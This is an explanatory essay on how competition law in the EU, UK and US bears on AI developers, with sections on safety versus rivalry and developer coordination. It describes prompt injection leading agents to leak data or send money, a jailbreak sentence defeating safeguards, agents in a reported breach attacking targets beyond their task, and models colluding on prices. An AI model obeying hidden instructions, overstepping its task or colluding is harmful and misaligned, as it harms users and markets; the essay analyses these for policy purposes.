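Large technology companies have mostly invested in frontier developers rather than buying them. Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Both developers agreed to use their investor's cloud services. The worry is that an investor could discourage the developer from competing with it, obtain exclusive rights to the developer's models, or keep the developer from switching cloud providers.

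European authorities examined these deals and imposed no conditions, largely because the deals did not count as mergers. EU merger law applies when one company gains lasting control of another. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the Commission had concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Under the ordinary antitrust rules, the Commission sent Microsoft further questions about exclusivity. Germany's competition authority had decided in 2023 that OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time of Microsoft's investments for German merger rules to apply.

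British law sets a lower bar, allowing the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. In March 2025, after more than a year, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had probably held such influence over OpenAI since 2019. It could have reviewed the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained actual control, and it found that Microsoft had not. In September 2024, the CMA decided that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant market in the UK.

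None of these decisions found the partnerships harmless. Microsoft's 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection also tested the limits of merger law, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA treated the deal as a merger and cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review the deal, but withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

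The DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, however small. According to the staff document, some gatekeepers have reported deals made mainly to hire a company's employees, in case these count as mergers. The requirement gives the Commission early warning but no new power to block a deal.

### The British regime

To receive strategic market status from the CMA, a company must have substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA then tailors its requirements to that company, whereas every EU gatekeeper faces the same general list of requirements.

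In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in general search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google should let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from search. Publishers seek a similar outcome from the European Commission's case, but the CMA could propose this measure without first proving an abuse.

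British law does not limit designation to a fixed list of services, so the CMA could designate a chatbot company without a new legal category. But it would have to show that the company's market power was entrenched, which is hard when the leading model can change every few months.

### Do the rules miss independent developers?

Yaşar and her co-authors argue that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) leaves out "generative AI behemoths" that offer none of the services it lists, whatever their size. Kirkwood takes this to mean that the DMA does not apply to OpenAI at all. Representatives of France, Germany and the Netherlands have supported adding AI to the DMA's list of services.

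The argument that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) does not cover AI developers was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The Commission now considers ChatGPT a search engine, and an assistant that shops or books travel could qualify as a virtual assistant. The argument applies better to Anthropic, because much of its business is selling other companies access to its models, and the DMA has no category for that. Article 102 would still apply, but only if the Commission could show that Anthropic was dominant in a particular market. That would be difficult while several developers compete for the same customers, and this competition would also leave less harm for a DMA designation to prevent.

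The Commission says it is waiting because AI is still maturing and its uses are changing quickly, existing duties already cover much of what gatekeepers do with AI, and competition law can deal with new kinds of conduct. It also wants to learn from its current investigations before deciding whether to start one on a new category. Adding a category would also take much longer than using the existing ones for search engines and virtual assistants, because it would require a market investigation and then an amendment by Parliament and the member states before the Commission could designate companies.

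Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition scholar, doubts that a new category would achieve much even then. She argues that most of the DMA's duties do not suit a standalone AI service. The rule on combining personal data would come too late for a model that has already learned from the data, and developers might respond by withholding features from Europe. Her point about training data is convincing, but other duties would suit ChatGPT well. OpenAI has announced that it will sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, so rules on fair ranking and advertising transparency would clearly be useful. Data portability rules would also help users who might want to take their chat histories to another assistant.

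The Commission's approach to categories is therefore defensible, but its approach to timing is weaker. Some respondents to the review wanted a period shorter than three years because AI services grow so fast. The Commission kept the three years and said that it could designate a company that did not meet the numerical thresholds. ChatGPT search went from 11 million to 186 million EU users in about two years, and a company that grows at that speed can become hard to challenge before the presumption applies. In such cases, the DMA allows the Commission to impose a limited set of duties on a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. At the time of the review, the Commission had never used that power.

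## When do competition rules and safety rules support each other, and when do they conflict?

Competition rules and safety rules support each other when customers need a second supplier, or when one regulator holds evidence that another needs. They conflict when competition rewards developers for skimping on tests, when compliance costs drive out small firms, and when a platform must open its devices to software it does not control. Senior members of the European Commission differ in which of these cases they have stressed.

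On 17 September 2026 Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, told an antitrust conference in New York that competition in AI reduces risk, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Her other remarks suggest that she meant the risk of large companies becoming too powerful. In June she had warned that "mega-powerful companies" were entrenching their influence through AI (MLex, 2026). In New York she said that a main aim of her enforcement had been to stop large technology companies from carrying their existing dominance into AI, according to the European Commission's *Newsroom*. She supported regulation as well as competition. Three days earlier, in Madrid, she had defended European rules as a way to spot problems with AI quickly, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026).

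Ribera's colleagues were more worried about speed. The day before her speech, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, who oversees the AI Act, said global competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing, according to AFP's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026).

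Ribera and Virkkunen can both be right, because dependence on a few powerful companies and accidents with hastily released models are different dangers. But a measure against one can make the other worse.

### More suppliers, and the weakest of them

Ribera's view is easiest to defend when the risk is a breakdown. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, while organisations with other security software kept working. A second AI supplier offers the same protection if customers can switch in time and the second model does not fail for the same reason.

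The last condition is doubtful. If two models each get one question in 100 wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same question only once in 10,000 questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their errors were far from independent. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the study has little bearing on shutdowns, and a second supplier still helps a great deal when one model shuts down. But a hospital that uses one model to check another's diagnoses gets less protection than it may think.

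Having more suppliers can increase the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one careless developer. If each of five developers independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing a model with a serious unnoticed flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

However, rivals have a motive to look for each other's flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. A monopolist might be more likely to miss a flaw than any one of the five competitors. We don't know how much more likely, but its chance of missing one would have to be more than four times as high as theirs to cancel out the effect in this example.

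### Does rivalry make developers less careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI safety race. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The world then escapes disaster with probability equal to the winner's *s*.

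Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The runner-up will give up all its precautions if that lets it win. The leader can therefore afford only as much safety as its lead covers:

*s* = leader's skill − runner-up's skill

If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), and the average probability of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1). That comes to 67 percent for two teams, 80 percent for four and 83 percent for five.

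More rivals increase the danger in this model, as Virkkunen's argument implies, but a merger authority that let the field shrink from five teams to four would lower the risk by only about three percentage points. The teams' attitude to losing matters much more. If each team considered a rival's safe success three quarters as good as its own, the leader could set its safety level at four times its lead, up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, the average risk would then fall to about 45 percent.

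These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single finish line, no customers and no regulator, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can lose business after a bad one. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studied a race with many rounds. When a team could win quickly, teams that ignored safety came out ahead and society was worse off. When winning took a long time, under some conditions society did better if teams took more risk. Rules that are right for a short race could therefore be too strict for a long one.

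Evidence from other markets suggests that the effect of competition on safety depends on whether customers or other people bear the harm. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers wanted their cars to pass but the exhaust affected other people. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. In English hospitals, where poor care harms the patients themselves, *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found the opposite effect. After a 2006 reform let patients choose their hospital at government-fixed prices, death rates improved more at hospitals with nearby rivals.

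AI involves both kinds of harm. A company whose coding assistant deletes its files will complain and may change supplier, so competition should encourage developers to fix that. The company gains nothing directly from a safeguard that stops the assistant from helping strangers build biological weapons, and may resent the safeguard if it blocks legitimate work. Competition therefore probably improves reliability much more than it improves protection against catastrophe. The emissions study also applies fairly closely to outside auditors of AI, since a developer that can choose among many auditors has a reason to choose a lenient one.

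There is less direct evidence about frontier developers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change. The clause shows that OpenAI expected that a rival's conduct could affect its own requirements, but not that it cut any particular test.

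European competition cases probably add little to this pressure. Opening WhatsApp or Android to more assistants makes a good assistant somewhat more profitable, but it does not create a new frontier developer. Breaking up the supply of chips might create one. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called rivalry among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and saw bigger competition problems in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

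A binding minimum safety standard would let the Commission pursue both competition and safety, because developers could not lawfully save time by falling below it. The AI Act only partly provides one, since developers set their own acceptable levels of risk and the AI Office has few staff to check them. Ribera's position therefore depends on how well Virkkunen enforces the Act.

### Who can afford to comply?

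A developer needs safety staff, secure computers and documentation whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A safety programme costing €20 million a year would equal 0.05 percent of turnover for a company with €40 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with €200 million. If that cost leads the smaller company to leave the market or sell itself to the larger one, safety regulation has increased market concentration.

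Something like this happened for a time after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week, the websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU users by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, mainly those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, although they lasted in advertising.

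The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are less likely to have this effect, because the heaviest apply only to models with systemic risk. A start-up avoids those if it builds on someone else's model or trains a small one. But if it sells a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, it will have other costs from December 2027, including risk management, documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties could also favour large firms, although the Act gives smaller ones some relief. Among model developers, the most exposed are those that have just crossed the systemic-risk threshold, such as a European challenger training its first very large model, and the Commission wants to encourage these companies. Governments can reduce the problem without weakening the standard by paying for some of the testing, as Britain does through its AI Security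 Institute. Public testing lowers developers' costs and prevents them from choosing who tests their models.

### When access creates a security hole

A gatekeeper's duty to open its operating system to rivals carries extra risk when the rival product is an AI agent. An agent may need to read the screen, open apps and act for the user, and broader access to a phone increases the damage it can cause when something goes wrong.

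The best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that can only summarise emails might then produce a false summary, while one with access to a banking app might send money.

Article 6(7) of the DMA lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop access from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software, provided it duly justifies them. The gatekeeper therefore has to identify the danger and show that a milder measure would not work. A warning screen might be enough for an agent that wants to read the calendar, and user confirmation before each payment might be enough for one that handles money. The exception covers only integrity, whereas the DMA's separate rule on messaging services also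 mentions security and privacy. A gatekeeper could therefore have trouble using the exception against an agent that leaks private messages but leaves the phone itself undamaged.

A gatekeeper's own assistant may have the same weakness. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending one email, without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Excluding rival assistants would not have protected Copilot users from it.

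Banking offers a possible model. EU payment law requires banks to let other companies access a customer's account if the customer agrees, but those companies must first be authorised by or registered with a financial regulator. A bank can refuse access if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, and must immediately report the refusal to its regulator. The DMA has no authorisation system for AI agents, so the platform owner makes the first judgement about its competitor's safety.

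### Safety as an excuse

A company can exaggerate a danger to keep a rival out, and European courts have dealt with this before. Hilti made nail guns and tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, arguing that the nails were unsafe. In 1991 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected this defence. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, but Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. The court held that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products that "rightly or wrongly, it regards as dangerous".

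A company can also break competition law with a rule that addresses a real concern. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it required apps on its phones to ask users for permission to track them. The authority accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but found that Apple's way of pursuing it was neither necessary nor proportionate. An authority therefore looks mostly at what a company did, and does not have to prove that the company lied about its motive.

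American officials have been similarly suspicious of developers' requests to coordinate a slower pace of development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

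A company's commercial interest in a safety rule is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is weak evidence about whether the rule is needed. A carmaker with good brakes, for example, would profit from a law requiring good brakes. Regulators who treated every safety claim as an excuse would also penalise companies that take precautions, so the tests and records behind a claim matter more than the company's reputation.

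### Passing on what a regulator knows

Safety regulators often see evidence that competition officials would struggle to find, and Article 74(2) of the AI Act requires some of them to share it. Market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems on the market, must report each year to the Commission and national competition authorities any information they find that may be relevant to EU competition law. For example, an authority might learn that a company gives its own products more reliable access to a model than it gives its customers' products.

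The reporting duty in Article 74(2) has limits. An annual report is slow for AI, since less than eight months passed between Meta's new WhatsApp terms and the Commission's order. It is also unclear how much of what the AI Office learns from frontier developers the duty covers, because it falls on market surveillance authorities and the Office supervises general-purpose models under other provisions. The AI Act protects trade secrets, and both the DMA and the EU's antitrust procedure allow officials to use evidence only for the purpose for which they collected it. These restrictions also protect candour, since a developer may disclose less about safety if it expects its disclosures to be used in an antitrust case.

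Information could also come from developers. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) raises the possibility that a large-scale breach of competition law could count as a systemic risk, which a developer would have to assess and report to the AI Office. The law firm calls the point unsettled but notes that the Code of Practice already mentions a model's tendency to collude with other models. Such collusion is the strongest example of a possible systemic risk, because agents that learned to fix prices together could do it across a whole market. A chatbot that drafts a cartel agreement is a weaker example, because the Act's definition covers risks specific to the most capable models, and a much less capable model can write a contract.

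The Court of Justice has addressed in more detail how regulators must work together. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from elsewhere without the users' consent. The authority relied partly on the GDPR, which other authorities enforce, and Meta objected. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court ruled that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken data protection law if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance.

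A national competition authority must first check whether the data protection authority or a court has already decided on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that decision, although it can draw its own conclusions about competition. If in doubt, it must consult the data protection authority, and it may continue on its own if that authority does not object or does not answer within a reasonable time. The EU Court of Justice based this on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. The same reasoning would probably apply to the AI Act, so a national competition authority could not declare a model safe after a safety regulator had found it unsafe.

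The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are writing joint guidelines on competition and data protection, and have invited outsiders to an online event about them on 15 October 2026. The European Parliament has requested coordinated guidance on the DMA and the AI Act, which would extend this kind of work to safety.

### Can two regulators fine a company for the same conduct?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing anyone twice for the same offence. In two judgments on 22 March 2022, the Court of Justice explained how this prohibition applies to companies subject to several sets of rules.

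The *bpost* case concerned the Belgian postal company's discounts. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million for discrimination in 2011, and the competition authority fined it about €37 million over the same discounts in 2012, for abuse of dominance. A Brussels court annulled the regulator's fine in 2016. The Court of Justice looked at whether the facts were identical, not at which law each authority had used. But it accepted that two proceedings on the same facts can be lawful if:

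- the two laws pursue different legitimate aims;
- clear rules make it possible to predict that both may apply;
- the authorities coordinate and act close together in time;
- the penalties together are no heavier than the offence deserves.

In *Nordzucker*, the German and Austrian competition authorities both brought cases against a sugar cartel. The Court held that two authorities enforcing the same prohibition on cartels have the same aim, so they cannot justify punishing the same facts twice by citing different aims. The Austrian authority could act only if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria.

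A safety fine and a competition fine are closer to the situation in *bpost*, because preventing large-scale harm and keeping markets open are plainly different aims. The aims of the DMA and Article 102 are harder to distinguish. According to its preamble, the DMA's objective is complementary to that of competition law but different from it, yet both sets of rules deal with powerful companies that keep others out.

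### A worked case

Suppose that two fictional companies, Halden and Corvo, have each trained models with systemic risk. Halden has worldwide turnover of €40 billion and is a gatekeeper for its phone operating system. Its own assistant can read the screen, open apps and make payments, and Corvo wants the same access for its agent. Halden refuses because it says an attacker could take over Corvo's agent through prompt injection and empty users' bank accounts. The July 2026 decisions on Android dealt with a real version of this access problem, but in this example safety is Halden's only argument.

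| | What officials would ask for | What they could order |
|---|---|---|
| DMA team | From Halden: a list of features its own assistant uses, its security tests, the milder measures it considered, and internal messages about Corvo | Access for Corvo, with conditions |
| Competition department, under Article 102 | From Halden: the same evidence, plus data on its market position and the effect of the refusal on rivals | An end to the refusal; interim measures if urgent |
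| AI Office | From both companies: risk assessments, model access for testing, incident reports and corrective measures | Safeguards, or restriction or withdrawal of a model |

The comparison between the two assistants would probably decide the DMA case. Suppose testers try 1,000 hidden instructions on each, and Halden's assistant obeys 30 while Corvo's obeys 40. Halden could hardly argue that refusing all access is strictly necessary when its own product is almost as easy to fool. If Corvo's assistant obeys 400, Halden could justify withholding access to payments until Corvo fixes the problem, but it would still have trouble justifying a refusal to let the assistant set an alarm.

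Under Article 102, the Commission would first have to show that Halden is dominant. The most useful precedent is the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused access to an app for charging electric vehicles. Under the ruling, a dominant company can refuse access if the technical means do not yet exist and providing them would endanger the security or integrity of its platform. If the only problem is that the means do not exist, the company must normally develop them within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate amount. Under the DMA, Corvo would get access free of charge.

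The AI Office could not order Halden to open its phones, and the DMA team could not order Corvo to repair its model. A risk assessment from the AI Office would help both, but the Office would have to decide whether the flaw fell within its remit. A few thefts are a matter for the banks and the police, but a flaw that let one attacker control agents on millions of phones might well be a systemic risk.

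The Commission would take the final decision in all three proceedings, and the companies could challenge each decision in the EU courts. Contradictory orders would therefore be less likely than if independent authorities were deciding, but a disagreement between Ribera's officials and Virkkunen's might never become public. If the Bundeskartellamt took up the case instead, it would probably have to consult the safety regulators under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*.

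Halden's maximum fines would be:

| Infringement | Share of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| DMA, first infringement | 10% | €4 billion |
| DMA, similar infringement within eight years | 20% | €8 billion |
| Article 102 | 10% | €4 billion |
| AI Act duties on models | 3% | €1.2 billion |
| Misleading information in a DMA or Article 102 investigation | 1% | €400 million |

A first DMA fine and an AI Act fine could together reach €5.2 billion, or 13 percent of turnover. If the DMA infringement were repeated, the maximum would be €9.2 billion. But refusing access to a rival does not in itself break the AI Act, so the AI Office would need a separate infringement, and Halden's defence might lead it to one. If Halden told the DMA team that no current agent can resist hidden instructions, but left that danger out of the risk assessment for its own model, the AI Office would want to know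 why. It would probably have to make its own request for the documents, because of the limits on using DMA evidence. Since the missing assessment and the refusal are different facts, the ban on double punishment would not prevent both fines.

If the Commission fined Halden for the refusal under both the DMA and Article 102, the fines would be much more vulnerable in court. The two caps add up to €8 billion, but both fines would be for the same facts, so the Commission would have to satisfy the conditions in *bpost*. Because the Commission enforces both laws, it could avoid the problem by choosing one of them, as it did when it used Article 102 against Meta over WhatsApp.

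## May rival AI developers lawfully agree to slow down for safety?

Rival developers can lawfully warn each other about security flaws, and they can probably adopt a common safety test. An agreement to delay more capable models would probably break both American and European competition law, unless a government required it or a statute protected it. In 2026, several frontier developers called for a slower pace, and one group of customers has sued them over it.

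### How the question arose in 2026

In July, Senators Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) and Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) introduced a bill on sharing information about AI threats. It was the most modest of the year's proposals, because companies can warn each other of an attack without agreeing to change what they sell. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also tried to attach an antitrust exemption to defence legislation. Congress had enacted no exemption by 18 September. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

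On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and that, in the Hugging Face breach, a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet.

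His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would spend more time making their models safe.

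Amodei's legal request was narrower than his plan. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the US government to mediate between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would not cover an agreement to limit progress, which his second step requires. Law360 later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

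Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the day the essay appeared. Altman later said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the idea itself and said that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely.

On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the EU would arrange a discussion with major developers on how public authorities can "support the industry's efforts to pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*). She gave no date, named no companies and offered developers no exemption from Article 101. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, 2026, *EU's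 von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*).

US officials were much less welcoming. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and blamed a "conspiracy". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later accused the companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted protection from new competitors.

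### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They say the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to.

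The subscribers' theory of harm is unusual because no price went up. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that competition would have made worth $25. On this theory the subscriber has lost $5 a month, which American law would triple to $15. The subscribers concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, since it was only days old. That is a serious problem for their damages claim, but it matters less for the injunction they also want, because a court can grant one against a threatened loss.

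The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint also uses the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the conduct was legally risky. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

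Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it describes actual contact between rivals. The public posts are weaker evidence. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which expresses an opinion but does not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, but that step involves admitting outside evaluators, not delaying releases. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, and similar behaviour by several companies is not enough. The request for a waiver is also weak evidence, since a company that wants to obey the law has good reason to ask for one. American law protects joint lobbying, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to it.

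The defendants had not responded by 3 October, but their deadlines were not until 14 and 15 October. The court has scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. It has not certified a class, which it must do before the four can sue on behalf of other subscribers.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in San Francisco to stop all further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger. The subscribers in *Buist* use some similar statements as evidence that the companies agreed to do too little.

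A company could in theory win or lose both cases, because they concern different conduct. *Buist* is about an agreement, whereas the nonprofits object to what each company does on its own. If a court ordered all five companies to stop, they could obey the order without making an agreement with each other. A joint settlement would be riskier, since the five competitors would be negotiating the terms on which they all slow down.

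### How courts judge agreements between competitors

American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the defendants can respond by showing that it benefits competition, and the court considers whether they could have achieved those benefits in a less harmful way. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, are normally illegal "per se", which means the court does not ask whether the companies had a good reason.

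Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide that it was too dangerous for their profession.

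European officials ask first whether an agreement has the object or effect of restricting competition. If it does, the companies can still defend it under Article 101(3) by proving four things:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

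These conditions let Europeans make safety arguments that are largely unavailable to American companies. A second route once seemed possible, because the Court of Justice had accepted in earlier cases that certain professional and sporting rules could fall outside Article 101 if they served a legitimate public aim. In its 2023 *European Superleague* judgment, the Court ruled out this argument for agreements whose object is to restrict competition, so those agreements can be lawful only if they meet the four conditions.

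### Sharing vulnerability reports

The easiest agreement to defend is a promise to share reports of flaws. Suppose one developer discovers a sentence that makes both its own model and a rival's ignore their safeguards. If it warns the rival, the rival can repair its product, and customers lose nothing.

The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave private companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging threat indicators and defences. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily. It also covers only cybersecurity. A trick that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a serious flaw but probably doesn't count as a cyber threat, so a law on AI threat information could fill a gap.

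AI developers that share reports of safety flaws risk breaking competition law if they also reveal their commercial plans. A useful report describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how to fix it. If the sender adds that it will postpone its next model until March, the recipient gains valuable information about a competitor's plans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement if competitors use it to remove uncertainty about what they will do next. Developers can reduce this risk by having engineers send the reports through an independent body and leave out release dates, prices and plans for computing power.

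A sharing group can also harm the companies it leaves out. ProMarket raises this concern about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 40 large companies early access to a powerful model so that they could secure their systems. Members get a head start over rivals outside the group, and ProMarket suggests that a court might treat the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se. That seems unlikely if Anthropic alone chooses who gets access, because a joint refusal requires the members to agree to exclude someone. It would be more likely if members could veto their competitors.

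### Adopting a common test standard

Developers might agree to run the same tests for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in the same form, which would let customers and regulators compare models. Such agreements are common in other industries, and courts normally judge them under the rule of reason.

The usual danger is that incumbents write the standard to suit themselves. American building codes relied on a private fire-safety association to decide which materials were safe. In 1980 steel producers feared that it would approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, so they packed its annual meeting with 230 new members and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel producers could be liable. An AI test could similarly favor incumbents if it required equipment that only the largest companies own.

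US law offers some protection to developers that set up a joint testing programme. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, they face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The Act excludes most agreements about marketing or distributing products, so it would not protect a promise to keep a model off the market.

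Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can obtain it on fair terms. AI safety tests can easily meet the conditions on open participation and voluntary use. Transparency is harder, because a public test for biological weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. An independent laboratory could keep the questions secret and still explain publicly how it chooses them and scores the answers.

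Legal uncertainty may already limit joint testing. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. A March 2026 article in Lawfare suggested that they may have feared more scrutiny if they shared unreleased models. That is a guess, and both companies also had commercial secrets to protect. Testing a model before release is far more useful, because the developer can fix it before customers get it.

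The legal position changes if developers agree on what happens after a failed test. Five companies that promise each other not to release a model that failed have agreed to limit supply, whereas a company that decides this independently has made no agreement.

### Delaying more capable models

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most detailed proposal for a conditional slowdown. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause work on it and then notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone found a way to reduce the danger.

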